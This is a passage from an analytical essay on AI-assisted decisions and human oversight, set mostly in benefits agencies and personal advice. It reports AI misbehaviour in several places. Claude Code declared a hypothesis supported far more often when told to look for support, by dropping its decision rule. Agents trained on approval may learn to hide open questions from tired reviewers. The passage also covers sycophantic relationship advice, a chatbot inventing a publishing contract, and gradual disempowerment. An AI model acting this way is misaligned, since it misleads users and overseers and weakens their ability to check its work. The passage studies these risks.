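The Anthropic trial couldn't produce this effect, because separate coin flips gave different analysts' agents different preferences. Ordinary use has no such randomization, so an agent that picks the same options in 91 percent of runs would push all its users toward the same options. According to IT之家, the researchers warned that many teams using one model could reach a "false consensus", which could make AI safety reviews less independent. Agents can also narrow the range of opinion when they answer on people's behalf. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) found that agents built to represent particular people gave more similar answers than the people themselves did.

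Evidence from social science suggests that AI does not always make research more uniform. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two coding agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed. Each agent did the whole study 20 times with no person involved. Codex, OpenAI's agent, used roughly as wide a range of methods as the human teams. Claude Code used a wider range, running an average of 53 statistical models per attempt compared with about 16 for a sample of the human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

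This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 91 percent figure, because an agent that tries fifty methods when asked for a full study may still favour the same one whenever someone asks it to pick. The agents did seem to vary less than the human teams in which survey questions they combined into an overall measure of support for social policy. Selecting those questions is a choice of what to measure, like the choice between any job and a job that lasts a year.

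Alizadeh and colleagues found the greater danger in the conclusions agents drew from their estimates. Telling the agents to adopt an anti-immigration researcher's outlook changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. But when the researchers told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of its attempts declaring the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent, while its estimates barely changed. It did this mainly by leaving out the rule for deciding what counts as support. A manager who read only the conclusions would have come away with the opposite view of whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

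Uniformity has advantages for a benefits agency. Suppose the rules don't say whether caring for a sick parent excuses a missed appointment. If 200 officers decide for themselves, an applicant's income may depend on which officer gets his file. If they all follow one AI system, applicants in the same position will get the same answer, which is fairer in one respect. But the system's answer will then work as a national rule, although no legislator or director adopted it and each officer thinks she is using her own discretion. An applicant who asks a second officer to reconsider will probably get the same answer, because that officer follows the same system.

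Lasser considers what would happen if governments openly used an AI system's instructions to steer their staff's work. Officials could then debate the answer about sick parents before the system applied it, and someone would have to defend it. The officers would have no more say over individual cases than before, but the agency would at least know that it had made a rule.

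## Losing the ability to decide otherwise

If every officer in a country follows the same system, they can correct its mistakes only if they can still judge claims without it. After some years, their department may employ nobody who knows when to override the system, even if the override button still works and nobody is penalised for pressing it.

### Kept for the rare failure

Engineers ran into this problem in industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who automate a process leave the human operator with the tasks they couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

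A skilled operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years only monitoring the process may overshoot, and then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from his own correction. He also takes over when the process is already going wrong, so he needs to be more skilled than average.

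Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge notes that people remember best what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know its current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before taking over, to see how the process was behaving. A benefits officer who opens one file in fifty has little sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, so she may not notice an unusual one.

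In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring many automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would lack their skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the erosion of an ability someone already has, from never-skilling, the failure to develop it because AI does the work that would have taught it. Ana, the officer who reads the whole file, may have learned her job before the system arrived. If so, the agency's oversight could look sound until she retires.

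Even with practice, operators would face what Bainbridge calls an "impossible task" when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than they do, then asks them to judge whether those decisions are acceptable. This is less of a problem when an error is easy to see once someone looks, as with a missing hospital letter, than when the system weighs hundreds of facts at once.

### Measured losses

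The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from doctors in Poland who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 specialists with an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their four centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

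With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3 percent, no better than before doctors began using the system. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing doctors using it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

Other things changed at the same time, however. Poland suspended its national screening programme, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that this workload could explain the fall. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A doctor who is used to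 seeing a box drawn around each growth might search less carefully without them. Patients would be no better off, but a habit should be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so the table shows how each group changed over time but can't be used to compare the two countries' rates.

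| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors were no better or worse without AI than they had been at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped.

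A Japanese study casts some doubt on that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection without AI did not decline, even though the centre was still using AI. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The Norwegian trainees were also gaining experience throughout, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

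These results suggest that a few months of using AI is unlikely to cause a large, lasting loss, but a smaller or temporary one is still possible. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI performed better later, although the study included only six doctors.

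Benefits officers who use AI may be at greater risk of losing their skills than doctors who use it during colonoscopies. The doctor still guides the instrument and searches the bowel, so she keeps practising most of her skill, while an officer who approves finished recommendations practises very little of hers.

### Missed practice and thinking less

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from that of a busy season. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some participants use GPT-5 while working through 12 fraction problems, then took it away without warning. These participants solved 57 percent of the last three problems and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

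That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This rule removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it.

A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the practice began. Among the 585 people included, the gap was smaller, at 71 percent versus 77 percent. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. Participants who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may also have differed in motivation.

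The people with AI had practised less that day, and may no longer have wanted to struggle with a problem when correct answers earned them nothing extra. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't erase someone's knowledge of fractions, so this is evidence about missed practice and effort. It shows how deskilling could begin, but not that it has happened.

People's reports that they think less are even weaker evidence that they have lost an ability. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But someone may think less about a task because it now needs less thought, and still be able to do it unaided. Others may lose an ability without noticing, because the AI keeps their results good. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes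 Eric Poon of Duke Health as saying that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI isn't there, but doctors who feel uncomfortable may still perform as well as before.

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in the same article, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they no longer need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications. This reasoning applies to skills whose only purpose is to produce a result. But an officer's ability to judge a claim also lets them check the system, and a better system doesn't replace that check unless someone else can tell that it is better.

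### Agents that train on approval

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents wear down the abilities people need to supervise them, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent that gathers evidence, makes a plan and carries it out gives its user fewer chances to look for evidence or consider alternatives. When a rare case needs human intervention, the user is out of practice and doesn't know the state of the task.

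The argument so far is Bainbridge's, applied to AI. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by how frequently users accept their output. Tired users approve fluent explanations quickly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which encourage users to approve with even less thought.

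Suppose officers approve 98 percent of recommended refusals that come with a confident one-line reason, but only 90 percent of those that list unanswered questions about the applicant. A system trained to maximise officers' approval of its recommendations would learn to leave the questions out, even if nobody at the agency or the vendor intended this and the refusals with questions were more often correct.

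There is evidence for parts of the loop. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that were more inclined to agree with them. But they don't present a case in which researchers followed the same reviewers and system through the whole loop. Developers could interrupt the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the approved actions were right.

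People might adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to assess, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Their argument is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, but only long-term studies of people who supervise agents could show whether people fail to adapt.

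### Moral skill

An officer also needs to notice when a rule is about to treat someone badly. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people can lose this kind of skill too. She follows Aristotle in thinking that people learn to judge well by practising in situations that call for judgement. Good character depends on moral skill but also requires acting on it, since a person may see what kindness requires and not bother to do it. If machines take over the situations in which people practise, fewer people will develop moral skill. Vallor's examples include automated weapons and robots that care for the elderly. She also thinks technology could strengthen moral skill if people designed and used it differently.

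Suppose the rules excuse a missed appointment for "good cause". An officer might learn what that should cover by refusing a man whose mother had just had a fall, hearing his explanation, and later seeing the refusal overturned. If a system applies a fixed list of causes, her successor will know the list but may not notice that a case missing from it should also be excused. The successor could then see no reason to override the system, even with the time, the authority and a working button to do so.

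Vallor's argument is philosophical, and researchers can't count moral perception the way they count adenomas. Practice also doesn't always improve people. An officer who spends twenty years deciding claims by hand may become more perceptive or just more confident in her prejudices, especially if she never learns what happened to the people she refused.

### Organisations that cannot go back

An organisation can become unable to depart from AI advice even if its staff keep all their skills. For example, an agency might decide 4,000 claims a week with officers spending six minutes on each recommendation, which takes ten officers working 40 hours each. If a claim takes 45 minutes without the system, the same officers could decide only 533 a week, and the backlog would grow by almost 3,500 claims a week. The director has the legal power to switch the system off, but she lacks the staff time to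 do without it, much as Carla, the officer in the earlier example, lacked the hour she needed to override a recommendation.

Besides staffing, other changes could tie the agency to its system. If the agency keeps only the system's summaries of applicants' documents, officers will have little to work from when they decide a case without the system. If legislators shorten the deadline for decisions because the system is fast, deciding by hand will take longer than the law allows. A private insurer that went back to deciding by hand would also lose customers to competitors that answer within a day. Each adjustment may be sensible when the system works well, but together they can commit an organisation to the system without anyone having decided that they should.

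The agency could still change the system's rules, find another vendor or use a second system to check the first. But it couldn't reject AI advice altogether, and a long outage would stop most of its work. The example shows how an agency could get into this position, not how many have. Comparing agencies' staffing with the time it takes to decide a case by hand would help to find out.

### Gradual disempowerment

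Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people influence economies, governments and cultures through explicit means such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems can't function without them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers, so both have had to take some account of what people want.

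If AI does this work instead, that need weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and people without wages have less influence as customers. Losing influence in one area can also reduce it in others, because economic power affects politics and culture, which in turn affect the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence this way without any AI system seizing power. Elections might continue throughout, but voters would no longer have real control and, like the officer Eva with her disconnected override button, wouldn't know it.

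This is a forecast, and it goes far beyond the evidence on skills, which covers individuals doing a few tasks over periods from fifteen minutes to three years. It depends on the assumptions that AI will replace most human work, that anyone who holds back will lose out to competitors, and that institutions won't respond in time. Oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because some political scientists argue that governments funded by oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens. Norway, however, stayed democratic after it found oil, perhaps because its institutions were already strong.

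Kulveit and colleagues don't think human influence would be safe just because AI systems do what people ask, even though people could ask them to protect it. Every company could tell its own AI to compete as hard as possible, and together the AIs could produce a result that none of the companies' owners wanted.

Another reply is that people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But those democracies still depend on human workers and officials, many of whom have parents drawing a pension and expect to draw one themselves.

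Unlike a sudden takeover, a gradual process also gives people time to notice it and pass laws while they still can, but waiting makes the remedy more expensive. The benefits agency could have kept enough experienced staff when it first installed its system. Once it is down to ten officers, it would have to hire and train 65 more before it could decide every claim by hand.

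## People's own decisions made with AI assistants

A benefits officer refuses Felix's claim for unemployment benefit. Felix could appeal, take a warehouse job nearby, or move to another city and train as an electrician. He asks an AI assistant, which recommends the training, and he follows its advice. He has full formal agency, but it is less clear whether the choice is really his.

### Opting, converting and drifting

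In a 2006 essay, Ullmann-Margalit discussed "big decisions", which change the person who makes them, are hard or impossible to reverse, and leave that person aware of the life they didn't choose. As Ji presents her account, people *opt* when they see such a change as a choice and make it their own. They *convert* when something carries them into a new outlook without a real choice among alternatives. They *drift* when they reach it in small steps, without noticing that they are becoming committed. These terms don't describe how well things turn out, since people can drift into happy marriages or opt for careers that make them miserable.

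Ji argues that AI can make drifting or converting look like opting. Felix can't know in advance what life as an electrician in an unfamiliar city will be like, and living it may change what he wants. An assistant can estimate his chances of finishing the course, but he can't learn from any estimate whether he will be glad to have become that person. Ji worries that a confident recommendation makes this open question look like an ordinary prediction. Felix then works through an application, a budget and a moving checklist, all sensible steps, and later says that he chose his trade, though he may have drifted into it.

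In Ji's most dramatic example, a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems spent months talking to a chatbot. It praised his work, offered him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to a real place to sign it, but nobody came. The main problem was that the contract didn't exist, and a human fraudster could have done the same to him. A student choosing a degree is a better example of Ji's point because nobody has lied to her. She picks computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also automating the junior jobs it used to lead to.

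A confident friend could do most of this to Felix too. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets shape everyone's ambitions, but says the difference is "algorithmic compression", in which influences that are usually loose and open to revision become a single, finished-looking path before the person has had time to test it. This is partly plausible. Felix's friend might change his mind next week, and Felix's sister might disagree with both of them, whereas the assistant can produce a complete plan in a minute, and Felix may not ask anyone else. But these are differences of degree, and Ji doesn't measure them. Researchers could do so by following people who made similar decisions with an assistant, with a friend or alone, and asking what alternatives they had considered.

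The argument is also weaker for people who were already drifting. Someone who has stayed in a warehouse job for ten years because nothing else came up, and who then asks an assistant whether to do something different, has begun to treat his working life as a decision. The assistant might move him from drifting to opting.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm to people's agency in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked at the time of the study, gives the example of someone thinking of quitting a job. Claude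 might mislead them about which other jobs would suit them. The person might start to give more weight to pay or titles than to the creative work they care about, or might send a cover letter, drafted by Claude, that leaves out what motivates them.

On this definition, following advice isn't disempowering in itself. Losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can't navigate by the stars because they have GPS, a loss that isn't disempowering.

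The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. Occasionally asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild potential for distorted action, while handing over many decisions in several areas of life counts as severe. A Claude model assigned the ratings, and in a test more than 95 percent of them were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

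| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The averages are low partly because so many people use Claude for software. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. Typically, users asked what to say to a partner, received a complete message and apparently sent it.

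Some people who regretted a message came back and told the assistant things like "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in about 1 in 5,600 conversations, and signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in about 1 in 2,100. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may not return to tell the assistant.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Approval was below average when there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had actually gone against their values, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

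Training assistants on users' approval might therefore make the problem worse. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had one of Anthropic's preference models, which score responses during training, choose among Claude's answers to 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. This did not much change how common such replies were. In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether this reflects a change in the assistant, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings.

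The study doesn't compare AI assistants' advice with advice from people. The same rating scheme would probably flag a friend who told someone over fifty messages that her boyfriend was toxic and that she must leave him. Anthropic also stresses that users took an active part, asking for verdicts and scripts and usually accepting them, rather than being passively manipulated. A good friend might eventually refuse to keep writing someone's messages for her, but many friends would continue.

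Later work suggests that relationship advice remains a weakness. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6 percent of a million conversations sought advice on what to do in the user's own life. Willison (2026) quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic (flattering users or giving in to them too easily) in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships. Someone who asks whether her partner is manipulative has usually described only her own side, so an assistant that agrees too readily makes her first impression seem more authoritative.

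### Cognitive surrender

Experiments can measure how often people adopt an assistant's wrong answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator.

Their three experiments used seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random.

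| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, set to be wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80 percent of the time. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those without it, at 77 points out of 100 compared with 65, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

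The 80 percent figure exaggerates the chatbot's effect, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without it. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. If it affected only the 53 percent of cases in which people consulted it, they gave about 27 fewer correct answers per hundred consultations. If right and wrong advice came equally often, people with the chatbot solved about 51 percent of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it.

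In another experiment, rewards and feedback helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the group without rewards or feedback. Felix has a lot at stake in moving city, but he won't get such quick feedback. He will wait years to find out whether it was a good idea, and he will never see how the warehouse job would have gone.

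Shaw and Nave infer surrender from people's answers, but someone could read the chatbot's explanation carefully and still be fooled by it. They also had no group that received the same answers from a person. In studies that made that comparison, an AI label made a difference to the Greek teachers but not in the Dutch experiments. "Surrender" may therefore describe how people treat any fluent helper, human or AI, when a puzzle is annoying and little depends on it.

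### Testing the assistants

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to test assistants rather than their users. They define human agency as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future through action, and chose six behaviours they think support it. A language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour, and 25 models answered them. Another model scored each answer out of ten, deducting points for faults. For example, when a student asked for hints about a statistics problem, an answer lost seven points for giving away the solution and four for asking no guiding questions.

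| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out something crucial | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares about something odd, such as palindromes, at the expense of something like money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Slips one false statement into a dense paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and plans to act on the answer | 39% |
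| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be a partner or a financial adviser, for instance | 33% |

Following instructions supports some of these behaviours and undermines others. An assistant that does what it is told will help someone choose a flat for its palindromic house number, but it will also tell them to quit their job if they ask it to decide. xAI's models did well on respecting odd values (52 percent) but were the worst at leaving important decisions to the user (18 percent). Anthropic's models had the best overall scores and got 60 percent for leaving decisions to the user, but were the worst at respecting odd values (25 percent).

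Newer models weren't reliably better. The study's most recent models, from 2025, asked far more clarifying questions than most older ones. But the scores of Anthropic's models for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90 percent in the Claude 3.5 generation to between 12 and 24 percent in the Claude 4 generation.

People disagree about what supports agency, and the scoring reflects one view. In the tests on important decisions, the user gives a reason for wanting the assistant to decide, such as stress. If he has thought about it and is content to hand over the decision, he has the will he wants in Frankfurt's sense, and an assistant that refuses is arguably overriding him. A friend who said "I'd quit, and here's why" would also lose marks, though few people would feel that the friend had taken over their life. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a target.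 When 468 people marked a sample of the answers, they often disagreed with one another, and the AI marker agreed with their average more closely than individual people did.

### Options people did not have before

Assistants should be judged by what people could do without them, as well as by what they might distort. Felix always had the right to appeal against the refusal. But if he doesn't know that a hospital letter could excuse his missed appointments, can't afford a lawyer and has never written a formal letter, he lacks what Sen would call the real freedom to use that right. An assistant that explains the rule and helps him draft the appeal gives him an option he lacked. Ji describes an account by Alex London and Hoda Heidari in which assistance is good when it expands people's effective opportunities to pursue their life plans, without paternalism, deception or domination.

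Many users describe gains of this kind. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an interview study covering 159 countries, a freelancer in the United States credited Claude with piecing together a medical history that led to a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. The participants were Claude users who had agreed to talk to Anthropic's AI interviewer, so they were probably keener on AI than most people. But according to DIGIT, 22 percent of them raised concerns about autonomy and agency, and 16 percent about losing mental abilities.

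Other evidence indicates that most users stay in charge. Anthropic (2026) gave outside researchers access to summaries of usage data, and a Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude produced. More than half of the conversations involved tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. This suggests that people rarely hand decisions over entirely. But an assistant can still considerably influence someone who sets the direction. The analysts in the farming trial also knew what they were trying to find out, but their agent steered how they did it.

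More options don't necessarily leave people better off. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained interaction with AI, neither of which found a lasting benefit to well-being. But well-being is different from agency, and someone who wins an appeal they were entitled to bring may be no happier for it.

Ji's strongest reply to the optimistic case is about who benefits. An assistant's advice is one opinion among several for someone with a lawyer in the family, but it may be the only one Felix gets, so he gains the most when it is right and has the least protection when it is wrong. If the assistant wrongly rates his appeal as hopeless, he will probably drop it. But without the assistant he might never have known he could appeal, so even one that discourages some good appeals could leave people like him with more real options.

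## How to tell whether the human made a difference, and what records show

Felix's refusal letter carries an officer's name. If he complained that nobody had considered his claim, the agency might reply that its officers reject 5 percent of the system's recommendations, so they can't just be accepting every one without thought. That figure is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject. It is easy to collect because the software already stores both the recommendation and the final decision, but it is very weak evidence of whether the officers made a difference.

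### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two offices each receive 100 recommendations to grant or refuse a benefit, 5 of which are wrong, and each office overrides 5. The first office reads the files and catches all five errors. The second overrides five at random, so it catches an average of 0.25 errors and catches none more than three-quarters of the time. It also overturns an average of 4.75 correct recommendations. It therefore ends up with an average of 9.5 wrong decisions, compared with 5 if nobody had reviewed the recommendations.

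A low override rate isn't necessarily bad. Officers who reviewed perfectly would override the system exactly as often as it was wrong, which in some months might be never. But if the system's error rate is known, the override rate limits the share of errors officers could have caught. For example, if the system is wrong in 20 percent of cases and officers override 5 percent, they caught at most a quarter of the errors.

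It is more informative to count right and wrong advice separately:

- correct advice followed = correct recommendations accepted ÷ all correct recommendations;
- wrong advice rejected = wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all wrong recommendations.

| Office | Override rate | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
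| Overrides at random | 5% | 95% | 5% | 9.5 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 |

Psychologists combine two such rates into one measure of *sensitivity*, using signal detection theory, which deals with how well people can tell a signal from noise. Here a hit is overriding a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm is overriding a correct one. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

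where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The office that overrides at random has the same hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is zero.

This measure, d′, separates officers' ability to spot errors from their willingness to act. Suppose an officer overrides 60 percent of wrong recommendations and 5 percent of correct ones. Her d′ is about 1.9. Her agency then starts blaming staff for bad overrides, and she becomes more cautious, overriding 33 percent of wrong recommendations and 1 percent of correct ones. Her d′ is still about 1.9. She can tell good recommendations from bad ones as well as before, so the agency should change how it assigns blame instead of retraining her. But d′ would greatly underestimate the ability of Carla, whose supervisor blocks her overrides, unless the agency also asked her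 what she privately thought of each case.

All these measures require someone to know which recommendations were wrong. An agency could ask experts to decide a random sample of files again without seeing the recommendation. But if the system errs in 1.6 percent of cases, they would have to go through more than 3,000 files to find 50 errors. A handful of errors isn't enough, because catching five out of five is compatible with a long-run catch rate as low as 48 percent.

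### Planting errors and swapping the advice

A cheaper method is to plant recommendations that the tester knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. In the benefits office, a tester could take a file containing a valid hospital letter, attach a recommendation to refuse, and stop the refusal from going out if the officer approved it. If officers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the tester could estimate their catch rate at 60 percent, give or take about 14 points. The tester would also have to count false alarms, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

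The result applies only to the kind of error planted. An officer who notices an ignored hospital letter may still miss a subtle misreading of the law. Frequent tests also make errors more common than usual, which may make officers more alert than they normally are.

Sometimes there is no error to plant, because the rules don't settle the question or several answers are defensible. Researchers can then assign the advice at random and calculate the flip rate, as they did in the Anthropic trial with the fictional farming cooperative. For two options, A and B, the flip rate is

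P(choose A | advice A) − P(choose A | advice B),

where P(choose A | advice B), for example, is the chance that people choose A when advised to choose B. A flip rate of zero means that the advice makes no difference to how often people choose A. At 100 points, the advice settles every choice.

The trial's flip rate of 72 points and the analysts' 86 percent agreement with their agent are the same result in two forms. Call the two probabilities in the formula a and b. People agree with the advice with probability a when it favours A, and 1 − b when it favours B. If each kind of advice comes up half the time, then

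agreement = ½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

Since a − b is the flip rate, a flip rate of 0.72 gives an agreement rate of 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86.

The agreement rate and the flip rate diverge when a system gives the same recommendation in most cases. If it recommends refusal in 90 percent of cases, and officers refuse 95 percent of applicants whatever it recommends, they agree with it in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86 percent of cases. That is the same share as the analysts, but the officers' flip rate is zero.

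Assigning advice at random to real claims would be indefensible when the law requires a particular answer. An agency could instead use invented files or compare real cases just above and below a cut-off. If the system recommends refusal below a score of 50, applicants who score 49 and 51 are nearly alike but receive opposite recommendations. A large gap between the officers' decisions in the two groups would almost certainly come from the recommendations.

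| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A log of recommendations and decisions | Whether the overrides were right |
| Right and wrong advice counted separately | A known correct answer for each sampled case | Whether people who agreed had read the file |
| Sensitivity (d′) | The same, with a fair number of errors | Good judgement that reviewers can't act on |
| Planted errors | Believable errors and a way to stop them taking effect | Errors unlike the planted ones |
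| Flip rate | Opposite advice on comparable cases | Whether the influence was good, and options the advice never mentioned |
| Review time | A log of when reviewers open and close each file | What they did with the time |

The flip rate is the only measure of judgement in the table that works when there is no correct answer. Even then, as in the Anthropic trial, it doesn't show whether people were persuaded by the AI or deferred to it.

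### Classifying the arrangement itself

Another approach is to examine how the process is built before looking at anyone's behaviour. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) do this in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can calculate. They model the human as the oracle in an *oracle machine*, an abstract computer that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer.

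One way to tell whether the human made a difference is to count the *real queries* the machine makes. A query is real if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. Being able to stop the machine doesn't count, because stopping it produces no result. The count separates arrangements into three kinds.

| Arrangement | Mathematical counterpart | Real queries | In a benefits office |
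|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Total function: the output depends only on the input | None | The officer can let the system's decision through or halt it |
| Endpoint action | Many-one reduction: one question, whose answer is the output | One, at the end | The officer sees the system's work, then grants or refuses |
| Involved interaction | Turing reduction: any number of questions along the way | More than one, with no fixed limit | The system keeps asking the officer about the case and continues from her answers |

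The definition shows what was wrong in Eva's case without any data about her. Her screen had two buttons, but both led to the same letter, so the system never made a real query. Ben's case meets this standard because he could have changed the outcome, and the classification doesn't depend on whether he opened the file. The definition therefore tests whether a reviewer's decision can affect the outcome, while the other measures test whether the reviewer made an assessment.

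Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people the most influence and reveals more of what the machine is doing. They accept that a long series of questions may still barely affect the result. They also point out that a machine could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a mathematically equivalent single choice from 2²⁰ options at the end, but nobody could use a list of over a million options. Classifying a real system can also be hard, because proving that a person's answers matter requires analysing the whole process, not just a few examples.

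### Poland's unemployment profiles

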